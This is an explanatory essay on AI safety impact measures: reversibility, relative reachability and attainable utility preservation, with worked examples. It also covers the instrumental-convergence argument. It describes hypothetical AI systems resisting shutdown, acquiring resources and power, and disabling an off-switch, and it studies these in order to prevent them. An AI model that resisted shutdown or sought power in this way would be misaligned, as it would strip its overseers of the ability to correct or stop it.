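# Reversibility and opportunity cost as measures of an action's impact, and the instrumental-convergence argument behind them

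## Why anyone would measure an action's impact

An impact measure is a rule for scoring how much an agent's action changes the world. In AI safety research, an agent is any system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or software that carries out tasks on a computer. Researchers proposed impact measures because nobody knows how to write down a goal that covers everything people care about. An agent that also has to keep its impact small should do less damage when its goal is badly written, even if its designers didn't foresee the damage.

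Researchers have worked most on two measures of impact. Reversibility is based on how far the agent could undo what it has done, and opportunity cost is based on how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The second measure relies on the older claim of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources.

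### What a stated goal leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose job is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can penalize breaking it, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and no designer will think of everything. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change an agent causes that its stated goal neither requires nor rules out.

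An objective that covers only the box gives the same score to a whole vase and a broken one, so the agent will break the vase if doing so saves any time at all. Better training would not help. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, restrict the problem to side effects that would remain even if an oracle gave the agent the best possible behaviour for its reward. They split the reward into a part about the task and a part about the rest of the environment. Designers get the task part roughly right because they have the task in mind, but they leave more out of the other part, which has to cover everything else that could happen. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test worlds for such failures, calls listing constraints one by one labour-intensive and brittle.

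The gap between an agent's stated goal and what its designer intended widens as the agent becomes more capable. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the examples "filter spam in this account" and "cure this person's cancer". A weak system pursues these goals more or less as intended. A very powerful one could also filter the spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy the cancer cells by killing the patient. The designer can add "and don't kill anyone", but as the system becomes more powerful, the designer has to add another clause about imprisoning people, and then another about their happiness.

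Amodei and colleagues argue for penalizing change because the present state of things may already reflect what people prefer, so a disruption nobody asked for is more likely to be bad than good. This holds only on average, since some changes are improvements. Lindner and colleagues point out that a factory controller that found a free way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its other work ought to use it, but an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so.

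### The form of the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the remedy as

U = u − μR

where u scores the stated goal, R measures the impact and μ is a weight that the designer sets. The product μR is the impact penalty. They want u to have an upper limit that the agent can come close to without much difficulty, and R to have none, so that no gain on the goal could pay for an enormous impact. R also needs a baseline, meaning the situation with which one compares the result of an action. Theirs is the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on.

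Much of the later literature states these ideas using a Markov decision process, a model of choice. In the example of the robot in a house, a *state* is everything the model records about the house at one moment, such as where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is one move, such as stepping left or picking something up. The model gives the probabilities of the possible next states, which depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the box reaches the kitchen. A *discount*, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With a discount of 0.9, a delivery n steps from now is worth 0.9ⁿ.

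The *value function* of a policy gives, for each state, the total discounted reward the robot can expect from there if it follows that policy. The optimal value function gives the highest expected total that any policy can achieve from each state. The same calculation works for any goal we specify, and it gives the goal's attainable utility, which is the most an agent could expect to achieve for that goal from its current state. The model also contains a *null action*, which is to do nothing. For the robot, this means standing still.

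Suppose the short route to the kitchen takes two steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes four steps and scuffs the carpet a little. A delivery is worth 0.81 by the short route and 0.66 by the detour. Let R be 1 for the short route, 0.1 for the detour and 0 for standing still. The penalty applies only once, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Weight μ | Short way | Detour | Standing still |
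|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.81** | 0.66 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.19 | **0.56** | 0 |
| 10 | −9.19 | −0.34 | **0** |

The robot takes the detour, as its owner wanted, when the penalty's weight is between about 0.17 and 6.6. It breaks the vase if the weight is zero and never moves if the weight is very large.

That comfortable range exists only because R is much lower for the scuffed carpet than for the broken vase. If R were 0.9 for the detour instead of 0.1, the robot would break the vase at every weight below 0.81 and stand still at every weight above that, so no μ would produce the detour. Armstrong and Levinstein warn of this problem with a powerful AI. The designer starts with a huge weight and lowers it cautiously, perhaps through a million steps in which nothing happens, and the next step skips the useful range and leads to dangerous behaviour. They suspect that in many cases no useful range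 exists, because people might report, discuss and act on the mere fact that the AI did something, and so cause large effects.

### Counting what has changed

The obvious candidate for R is a count of the features of the world that differ from the baseline. The result depends on which features are listed. If a living room is described by the position of each of forty books and by whether the vase is whole, a robot that shuffles the books while dusting the shelf causes up to forty changes, and smashing the vase causes only one. If the room is described instead by whether the shelf is tidy and by the position of every piece of porcelain, smashing the vase causes far more changes than shuffling the books. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is constant under one description of the environment and constantly changing under another.

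A finer description makes the problem worse. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that everything an agent does or leaves undone rearranges particles, and that the differences compound with time. It matters little if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been. So someone has to choose a coarser description. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, "twenty billion questions", uses millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The values of these variables sort possible worlds into cells. R is the largest difference, over all cells, between the probability of a cell given that the AI is on and its probability given that the AI is off.

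Using probabilities keeps the penalty small when an action has a large effect that the AI could not have predicted. Suppose an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast on election day. Partly for that reason, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by one vote. The probabilities hardly differ, because the AI could not have foreseen that the breakfast would change the result.

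The variables do not have to be things that anyone values. Armstrong and Levinstein hope only that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. But the choice of variables still matters. They have to exclude the AI's own electricity consumption, for example, because turning the AI on is enough to change it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, retell a worse problem. An AI calculates that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human being is trivial in comparison.

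Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized in proportion to the mass of waste it releases. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a little waste, mostly toxic, over one that produces more waste made up of harmless gases such as oxygen. The

penalty covers waste, but mass is the wrong measure of it. Adjusting the penalty's weight does not fix this, because a high weight makes the AI shut down the plant and a lower one leaves the risk that it releases poison.

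### Undoing an action, and what it leaves possible

One alternative to counting is to ask whether the agent could undo what it did. A robot can put back a chair it has moved, but it cannot restore a vase it has broken. The technical term is reachability, meaning how surely and how soon an agent could get from one state to another if it tried. *AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests that a side effect could be defined by how hard it is to return to an earlier state. Its test world for irreversible side effects borrows from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but never pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A refinement called relative reachability considers many states, not just the earlier one, and measures how much harder they have become to reach compared with the baseline. This approach needs a model of which states lead to which, but it does not need a list of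 precious objects. The problem of description partly remains, since somebody must still decide when two states count as the same.

The other alternative is to measure what else the agent could still do afterwards. The designer picks some auxiliary goals that the agent is not pursuing, and compares the utility it could attain for each after the action with what it could attain after the null action. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, penalizes any difference, whether up or down. If one auxiliary goal is to put flowers in the vase, smashing the vase is penalized because that goal becomes unattainable. Writers in this field call such a loss of ability an opportunity cost, a looser usage than that of economists, who mean the value of the best alternative forgone. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested a similar check, that switching the AI on makes little expected difference to any of a large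 set of utility functions. Their check concerns how well the world would turn out by each of those functions, whereas AUP concerns how well the agent itself could do.

The two measures can disagree about the same action. Say the owner of the house puts a master key on the table for a moment, and will pocket it for good if the robot does nothing. Taking the key is easy to undo. The robot can hand it back in one step, so at a discount of 0.9 the state in which the owner has the key remains reachable at 0.9 out of a possible 1. But with the key in its gripper the robot is three steps from a cellar that it could otherwise never enter, and the attainable utility of the goal "be in the cellar" goes from 0 to 0.73. The same happens to every goal behind every other locked door. Reversibility gives the action a low score and AUP a high one. (Had the key always hung on a hook within reach, taking it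 would have changed little by either measure, because the robot could already count on fetching it.)

A designer may well want an impact measure to give a higher score to an action that makes damage possible, even if the agent doesn't plan to cause any. Amodei and colleagues, for example, would prefer that a cleaning robot not bring a bucket of water into a room of delicate electronics, even if it has no plan to pour any there. They considered penalising *empowerment*, an existing measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, but found that this would not quite work because precise control is different from a large effect. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses gives the agent only one bit of control, since the agent can either press it or not.

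### The same means for different ends

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some things are useful to nearly every kind of agent, for nearly every kind of goal. A master key is a small-scale example, since it helps with most things a person could want to do in a house.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example was a robot that only plays chess, though the argument does not depend on that goal. In the transcript of a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasons that the robot will act to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it plays no chess while off, and letting that happen is a very poor action by its own values. It will also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because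 more of these helps with almost any goal.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the claim its name and its usual wording. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that attaining any of several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that many if not all of the proposed examples are forms of power, roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, although neither Omohundro nor Bostrom made much explicit use of that concept.

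Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People don't usually have a drive to fill in their tax returns, he noted, yet doing so serves most of their other aims. Even an agent with a goal as small as making 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources indefinitely, if getting them required no sacrifice and it could use them to keep checking its count. But he added that an agent may find the effort not worthwhile if it has no easy way to gather resources or if its rivals already hold them. The thesis covers which means an agent has reason to seek, but not what it will do to get them.

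If the instrumental-convergence thesis is right, an agent that gathers resources for its own goal also becomes better able to achieve most other goals. A penalty on changes in attainable utility should then apply to that gain even if the designer chose the auxiliary goals with little thought. If the thesis is wrong, or holds only in narrow circumstances, the penalty will work only as well as the designer's choice of auxiliary goals, and the designer will again have to draw up a list.

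## The view that impact is what cannot be undone

The best argument for measuring impact by reversibility comes from environmental economics. It assumes only that people often have to act before they know what they will want, not that irreversible changes are bad.

### The cost of deciding too early

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes the argument about developing natural land. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) makes it about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

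Suppose a planner controls a stretch of wild land for two periods. Developing the land yields 1 in each period and cannot be undone. Preserving it yields nothing in the first period. In the second, preserved land yields 3.6 if the plants that grow there turn out to be useful and nothing if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The planner will learn whether the plants are useful before the second period begins.

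| Plan | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Preserve for good | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Preserve now, decide later | 0 | 2.3 | **2.3** |

The third plan does best because the planner can still develop the land, and collect 1, if the plants prove useless. A planner who compares only the first two plans will build and lose 0.3 on average. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

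Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines *option value* as the average payoff of choosing after the news, minus the payoff of the choice that looks best on average before it. Here that is 2.3 minus 1.8, or 0.5. It can never be negative, since a planner who has heard the news can always do what they would have done without it. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's handbook on cost-benefit analysis, instead compares waiting with the best plan the planner could commit to today. That plan is development, so the gain from waiting is 0.3. The chapter also quotes the economists Dixit and Pindyck, who applied the same reasoning to company investments and called the lost option an opportunity cost, so reversibility and opportunity cost share an origin as measures of impact.

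Irreversibility alone adds no cost. If the preserved land paid either 2.4 or 1.2, the average would still be 1.8, but the planner would keep it wild in both cases. Learning the payoff before deciding would therefore be worth nothing, and the planner should develop at once, for 2.

Waiting can have irreversible effects too. In the OECD chapter's example of global warming, delay avoids spending on controls that may prove unnecessary but also allows irreparable damage. Option value is not always large, either. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the chapter describes, it justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling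 to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

The designer of a household robot is in much the same position as the planner. The designer doesn't know whether the owner will want the vase next week, and the owner may not know either. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) builds a penalty on this idea by rewarding an agent for remaining able to complete tasks that might come later. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna explained that it wouldn't matter whether the vase was broken if nobody were ever going to do anything else in the room.

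### How hard it is to go back

To turn this into a penalty, a designer needs a number for how reversible a change is. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper they revised in 2019, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under the policy π, E is the average over anything random, and γ is a discount. If the agent never arrives, γᴺ counts as zero.

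With a discount γ of 0.9, if the robot needs two steps to put a chair back, the old state has a reachability of 0.81. Now suppose the robot can try to glue a broken vase, and each try takes one step and works half the time. The reachability of the intact vase is about 0.82 if the robot can try as often as it likes, and 0.45 if it gets only one try. *Undiscounted* reachability sets γ to 1, so speed no longer matters and R is the highest probability of ever reaching the state. It is 1 for the chair, 1 for unlimited gluing and 0.5 for the single try.

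The *unreachability* penalty is 1 − R, where y is the baseline state. The undiscounted form penalizes the agent only for changes it might never reverse. The discounted form also penalizes the time a reversal would take.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, already used reachability to let robots explore safely. Krakovna and colleagues cite work by Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) and Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) in which the agent avoids actions that would make its starting state too hard to reach. Such an agent can learn a second policy, called a reset policy, only for returning to the start. When the reset policy is predicted to fail, the main policy is about to do something irreversible. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposes a learned quantity that rises when the agent makes a hard-to-reverse change, and uses the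 rise as a penalty.

All of this work rests on a simple guarantee that an agent able to return to its starting state can still achieve most of what it could have achieved from there. Suppose the agent can return in three steps, and take any goal whose rewards are never negative. The agent can go back and then do whatever it would have done originally, so at a discount of 0.99 it can still achieve at least 97% of what it could have achieved at the start. *Avoiding side effects in complex environments* proves a bound of this kind for the reward the designer had in mind, even if nobody has written that reward down. It also notes that an agent often can't keep its starting state reachable, because the world changes irreversibly. For example, if a candle burns down while a robot works, the robot can't return to a state in which the candle is longer.

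### One broken vase or two

A flaw in the unreachability penalty is that it doesn't discourage further damage once the robot has done something it can't undo. Suppose a room contains two vases that the robot can break but not repair. After it breaks one, it can't return the room to its starting condition, so the undiscounted penalty is 1. The penalty stays at 1 if the robot then breaks the second vase.

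Krakovna (2018) calls this a "what the hell effect" in *AI Safety*, a blog post about the work. It does most harm when the task requires an irreversible step. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, so it can never make one if its designer forbids it to make the starting state unreachable. A penalty is more flexible, because the reward for the omelette can outweigh it. But the first broken egg incurs the whole penalty. *Avoiding side effects by considering future tasks* points out that breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire would then count the same.

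Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability as the answer. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, x runs over all the states, and |S| is the number of states. The max with zero means that gains in reachability don't count, so they can't offset losses elsewhere.

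| Vases broken | Conditions still reachable | Unreachability of the start | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

After one vase breaks, the robot can reach only the current condition and the one with both vases broken, so it has lost two of the four conditions. After the second breakage, it has lost three. Breaking the second vase now adds to the penalty, which was the purpose of the change.

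The second breakage is penalized half as much as the first, and each later one half as much as the one before, so the "what the hell effect" is weaker but still present. In a kitchen with one vase and three eggs, breaking the vase first carries a penalty of 1/2, while breaking it after the three eggs carries a penalty of just 1/16. A robot that would have walked around the vase before cooking may well walk into it afterwards.

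Krakovna mentioned on AXRP that a designer can avoid this problem by measuring the reachability of sets of states instead of single states. If the sets are "the first vase is whole", "the second vase is whole" and so on, breaking each object adds the same penalty whenever it happens, but the designer then has to choose the sets.

Krakovna and colleagues tested both penalties in the box-pushing world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move, and a box stands in its way. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, and the agent can push it back later. But after pushing it back, the agent is on the other side of the box, so neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state. The unreachability penalty is at its maximum for both routes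 and gives the agent no reason to take the longer one.

The researchers trained each agent for 10,000 episodes with each of 20 random seeds. They scored the safe route as 1 and the corner as 0. The agent without a penalty scored 0, as did the agent with the unreachability penalty under all three baselines. Agents with a relative reachability penalty scored close to 1 under every baseline, as did agents with an attainable utility penalty.

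The researchers tried eight weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best, so a badly chosen weight was not the reason the unreachability penalty failed. This also helped the penalties that succeeded, because the researchers chose the weights using a score that reflected what the designer truly wanted. The designer of a real agent would not have such a score.

On AXRP, Krakovna accepted that the agent ending up on the wrong side of the box could look like a quirk of a toy world, but she thought it showed an important point, that irreversibility comes in degrees. A box loses some of its possible positions when it is against a wall and nearly all of them when it is in a corner.

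### Harms that a reversibility penalty misses

Some harms leave every state as reachable as before. Suppose a robot wakes its owner at three every morning by vacuuming outside the bedroom. By breakfast the flat is cleaner but otherwise unchanged, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is zero every night, even if this continues for years. Krakovna concedes in a blog post that people may care about some effects that don't reduce future options.

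Discounting helps a little here. If a robot leaves a crate in a doorway and could move it back in one step, the discounted unreachability penalty is 0.1 at a discount of 0.9. If that penalty applies each time the robot blocks the doorway, ten blockages add up to the penalty for breaking a vase beyond repair. At a discount of 0.99 it would take a hundred. The discount alone sets this ratio, regardless of how much the owner minds either event. A designer could also include the owner's tiredness in the state, but only after thinking of it, and impact measures were supposed to spare designers that kind of work.

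A defender can reply that the measure was never meant to catch every nuisance. Krakovna described side-effects research as a minimal kind of alignment, in which an agent may not do exactly what people want but at least avoids catastrophe. People can complain about a noisy vacuum cleaner and reprogram it. This reply is fair for a single household robot, but it leaves part of the original problem unsolved, since many of the side effects a designer fails to foresee will be nuisances.

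A second gap, which Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge, is that discounted reachability counts only the number of steps needed to go back, even though a single step may have a large cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) calculates such costs for planning problems in which an action can have several outcomes. In its example, every action a shopping agent takes costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10.

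The agent can reverse adding a product to the cart at a cost of 1. To reverse an order, the agent must cancel it or return the item, search again, and put the product back in the cart. If the product is still available, discounted reachability is 0.73 whether or not the item has shipped, because both cases take three steps, but the cost of reversing the order is 3 before shipping and 12 after.

Canonaco and colleagues distinguish the best-case cost of a reversal from its worst-case cost. For the order, the best-case cost is 12 and the worst-case cost has no limit, because the product may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it, which sends the agent back to searching. As long as every attempt has some chance of working, the agent is sure to succeed eventually, so undiscounted reachability would be 1, the maximum, even though the cost has no limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest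 that an agent should ask a person before it takes an action whose reversal cost has no acceptable upper limit. Even an easy reversal can't recover the time and computation already spent, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes about software agents.

Reachability also describes only what an agent could do, so a penalty for losing it gives the agent a reason to stay able to restore an earlier state, but no reason to restore it. Suppose a robot is rewarded for a clean floor and carries the dining chairs into the hall so it can mop. It could bring the chairs back, so the old arrangement is fully reachable in the undiscounted sense and the robot gets no penalty. It also gets no reward for bringing them back, so the chairs stay in the hall until the owner moves them.

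The same condition applies to the planner and the wild land. Preserving the land is worth 2.3 only if someone returns in the second period, looks at the news and makes a decision. Otherwise it is worth 1.8, less than developing it. Likewise, an agent that keeps options open does its owner little good if nobody ever checks what it did.

Restoring a thing may also fail to restore what mattered about it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes reversibility ratings for software tools, observes that people who have read a message still know its contents after the sender deletes it. The paper uses the ratings alongside, rather than instead of, a judgement of severity.

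### Which states to count

Relative reachability averages over all states, and the number of states depends on how someone describes the world. Suppose a room contains a vase, whole or broken, and a scrap of paper that can lie in any of nine places or be burnt. Of the twenty possible states, breaking the vase removes ten, for a penalty of 0.5, and burning the paper removes eighteen, for a penalty of 0.9. Burning the paper gets the larger penalty only because the description lists more places for it. Counting changed features had the same problem with books on a shelf, and switching to reachability has not solved it.

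The measure becomes useless if states are described in extremely fine detail. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the case in which returning to an earlier state means putting every air molecule back where it was. No agent could do that, so every earlier state would be out of reach whether or not the agent acted.

Krakovna replied that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that people care about. It should distinguish green vases from red ones if the owner has a preference, and ignore the molecules. She hoped that an agent trained on household tasks would learn suitable features, which designers could then use to define the measure. She had not tried this and did not know how difficult it would be.

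The 2018 paper offers another reply in an appendix, which is to count a state as partly reachable if the agent can reach a similar one. The credit is e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between the two states. An identical-looking replacement vase at a distance of 0.1 would give a credit of 0.90, and a mug at a distance of 2 would give 0.14. This solves the problem of the molecules, because a room with its air slightly rearranged is at almost no distance from the original. But someone still has to supply the distances, and to a person whose grandmother made the vase, the replacement may be no better than the mug.

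Even with a good description, there are too many states to check. A room with thirty yes-or-no features has about a billion states, and the exact measure needs the reachability of each state from every other, which is about a billion billion numbers. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact version is impractical beyond gridworlds. They suggest using a smaller set of representative states, perhaps ones the agent learns to reach during training. The penalty would then miss any loss that those states don't reflect.

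They also suggest weighting the states, because people value some much more than others, but weights on single states are awkward for this. Suppose one of the two vases is an heirloom and the other a jam jar, and the designer puts a weight of 0.4 on each of the two states in which the heirloom is whole and 0.1 on each of the other two. Breaking the heirloom then gets a suitably high penalty of 0.8. But breaking the jar still gets a penalty of 0.5, because half of the total weight is on states in which the jar is whole. Raising the heirloom's weight further doesn't change that. To make the jar's penalty small, the designer has to either stop distinguishing a whole jar from a broken one or put weights on sets of states, such as "the heirloom is whole", instead of on single states.

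Krakovna and colleagues propose learning the weights from human feedback. Krakovna said on AXRP that a sufficiently good description of states might make separate weights unnecessary, though she wasn't sure. Either way, the measure must include information about what people value in order to distinguish an heirloom from a jam jar.

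## The view that impact is a change in what can still be achieved

In 2018 Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, proposed counting goals instead of states. He defined impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals, and based a penalty called attainable utility preservation (AUP) on that definition. If the designer lists three goals that need the heirloom and one that needs the jar, the robot gets a larger penalty for breaking the heirloom than for breaking the jar, and nobody has to weight the states. The penalty still depends on information about what people value, which the designer now supplies through the list of goals.

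### Losing options and gaining them

Turner started from the idea that every action is a commitment. Suppose an agent stands at C on a line of four points, A, B, C and D, and can move one point per turn. It can reach B or D in one turn, but once it has moved to B, it needs two turns to reach D. If it is rewarded only for being at B, its reward does not reflect that D is now farther away.

He sorted actions by how they change the range of outcomes an agent can attain, compared with doing nothing. He called a narrowing of this range opportunity cost, and actions that widen it instrumentally convergent. AUP counts both as impact. Turning the planet into paperclips has an enormous opportunity cost because it leaves little matter or energy for anything else. Inventing a powerful general-purpose planning method greatly widens the range. Making one paperclip changes it very little.

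An action can remove some abilities and add others, as when a robot trades its spare battery for a master key. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) adds the sizes of the gains and losses, so they don't cancel out.

AUP's penalty differs from an economist's opportunity cost. Say a robot has one tin of paint, and its owner values a painted fence at 5 and a painted shed at 4. The opportunity cost of painting the fence is 4, and that of standing still is 5. Under AUP, standing still has no penalty, because AUP compares every other action with it. The penalty for painting the fence depends on how much it reduces the robot's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, such as "have a painted shed" and "have a full tin", regardless of how much the owner values them. AUP also penalizes gains in that ability, which an economist would not call a cost. Opportunity cost helps people who know their own preferences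 choose well, while AUP's penalty is a precaution in case the agent has the wrong preferences.

AUP also resembles empowerment, the measure of control that Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing. An agent's empowerment is the most information that its choice of actions can carry about what it will later observe. In a world without chance, it depends only on how many different results the agent could bring about in a fixed number of steps. Four possible results make 2 bits, and each doubling adds another bit. A key that lets a robot reach eight rooms instead of four therefore raises the robot's empowerment from 2 bits to 3. The key also raises the attainable utility of every goal that involves the new rooms.

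A penalty on empowerment would be small for a button that adds only one bit of empowerment but cuts the electricity to a million houses. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares pressing the button with leaving it alone for each auxiliary goal, so its penalty is large if many of those goals need electricity and the agent can't restore it.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) objects that empowerment depends too much on how one encodes the agent's actions. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), objects that empowerment changes abruptly with the number of steps one looks ahead. For example, with the master key, the robot could reach a locked cellar in three steps. If it observes only which room it is in, the key adds nothing to its empowerment over two steps but adds a new result over three. The attainable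 utility of "be in the cellar" has no such cut-off. At a discount of 0.9, it is 0.73 if the cellar is three steps away and 0.66 if it is four.

The first objection still partly applies to AUP. If a designer splits one action into several smaller ones and penalizes each, the total penalty can rise but never fall, because a gain and a later equal loss add up instead of cancelling out.

### The penalty and its scale

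*Conservative Agency* treats specifying a goal as a process with several rounds. The designer gives the agent a reward function, watches what it does, and corrects the reward. A mistake in an early round does lasting harm only if it leaves the agent unable to do well at the corrected task. Nobody knows in advance what that task will be, but a factory robot that wrecks an expensive machine has made many possible tasks harder, probably including the right one. An agent that preserves its ability to do many other tasks may therefore remain able to do the right one.

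The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could expect to achieve for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best for that goal. With ∅ for the null action, the definitions are

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

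Here R is the reward for the agent's actual task and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the robot stands by the table where the owner has briefly left the master key, and the designer has chosen three auxiliary goals. Each goal gives a one-time reward of 1 when the robot achieves it, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Take the key | Smash the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
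| Be in the cellar | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Be in the kitchen | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Put flowers in the vase | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| **Penalty** | 0 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| **Penalty ÷ scale** | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The scale is 0.81 + 0.66, or 1.47. At a weight of 1, the robot's penalty is 0.50 for taking the key and 0.45 for smashing the vase, even though taking the key gives it an ability and smashing the vase takes one away.

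The formula divides by the scale because the size of a reward is arbitrary. If the designer multiplied all the auxiliary rewards by ten, the best way to pursue each goal would stay the same, but the penalty would be ten times larger. Dividing by the scale cancels this multiplication, but not a constant added to every reward. If every auxiliary goal also gave a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the robot did, the penalty would stay at 0.73 but the scale would rise to 31.47, so the scaled penalty for the key would be only 0.02. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem with a second option, dividing by the penalty for some mild action. In the 2018 version, the mild action was making a single paperclip, and the designer set the agent's impact budget in paperclips. Neither option balances the auxiliary goals against one another, so a goal with rewards a hundred times larger than the rest would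 dominate the penalty.

Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the weight λ as how strongly the designer suspects that the reward is wrong. In their test worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. After that the agent can achieve nothing for any auxiliary goal, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent's total for finishing is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent therefore never finishes. A designer can start with λ above 1 and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein's warning about stepping over the useful range still applies, but in worlds like these the designer knows that the range can't extend above 1.

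The formula doesn't mention reversibility, yet it is lenient towards changes that are easy to reverse. The guarantee for an agent that can soon return to where it started covers gains as well as losses if the agent can make the trip both ways. *Avoiding side effects in complex environments* proves that if each trip takes at most k steps, the attainable utility of a goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most

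(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

The most the agent could achieve for such a goal is 1 / (1 − γ), so the limit is a small fraction of that when k is small and γ is close to 1. Moving a chair therefore gets a small penalty whatever the auxiliary goals are. The master key gets a large one because the robot can give the key back at any time but can't get it out of the owner's pocket.

### A paint bucket and an off-switch

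Two small examples in Turner's 2018 proposal show the arithmetic. In both, utilities run from 0 to 1, the penalty is the average change over the auxiliary goals, and the agent divides that penalty by 0.5, the penalty for a mild action.

In the first example, the agent can knock over a bucket, which paints the square next to it, or walk through a one-way door into a closet. The agent's goal is to have the square painted. The auxiliary goals are to have the square painted, to have it unpainted, to be in the closet and to be outside it. At the start, the agent can achieve any of the four.

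| Action | Goals it makes unattainable | Penalty | Scaled penalty | Goal achieved | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knock over the bucket | Unpainted | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | **1/2** |
| Enter the closet | Painted, outside | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent knocks over the bucket and then stops. The penalty cancels half of its reward, even though the designer asked it to paint the square. AUP doesn't distinguish a requested change from a side effect, and relies on the reward to outweigh the penalty. If the mild action had a penalty of 0.2 instead of 0.5, knocking over the bucket would score −1/4 and the agent would do nothing.

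The second example explains why AUP uses the absolute value, which penalizes an agent even for becoming more capable. An agent stands in the leftmost of three squares, and it believes there is a 95% chance that a person nearby will switch it off. Each of the three auxiliary goals is to be in a different square, and an agent that is off achieves none of them.

If the agent disables the switch, it can achieve all three goals instead of none in those 95% of cases. The penalty is 0.95, and the scaled penalty is 1.9. The agent's own goal is worth at most 1, so disabling the switch scores at most −0.9, while doing nothing scores at least 0. Switching itself off would also change the agent's attainable utilities in the 5% of cases where it would otherwise have stayed on, for a scaled penalty of 0.1. The agent therefore has a reason not to resist the shutdown and a weaker reason not to cause one.

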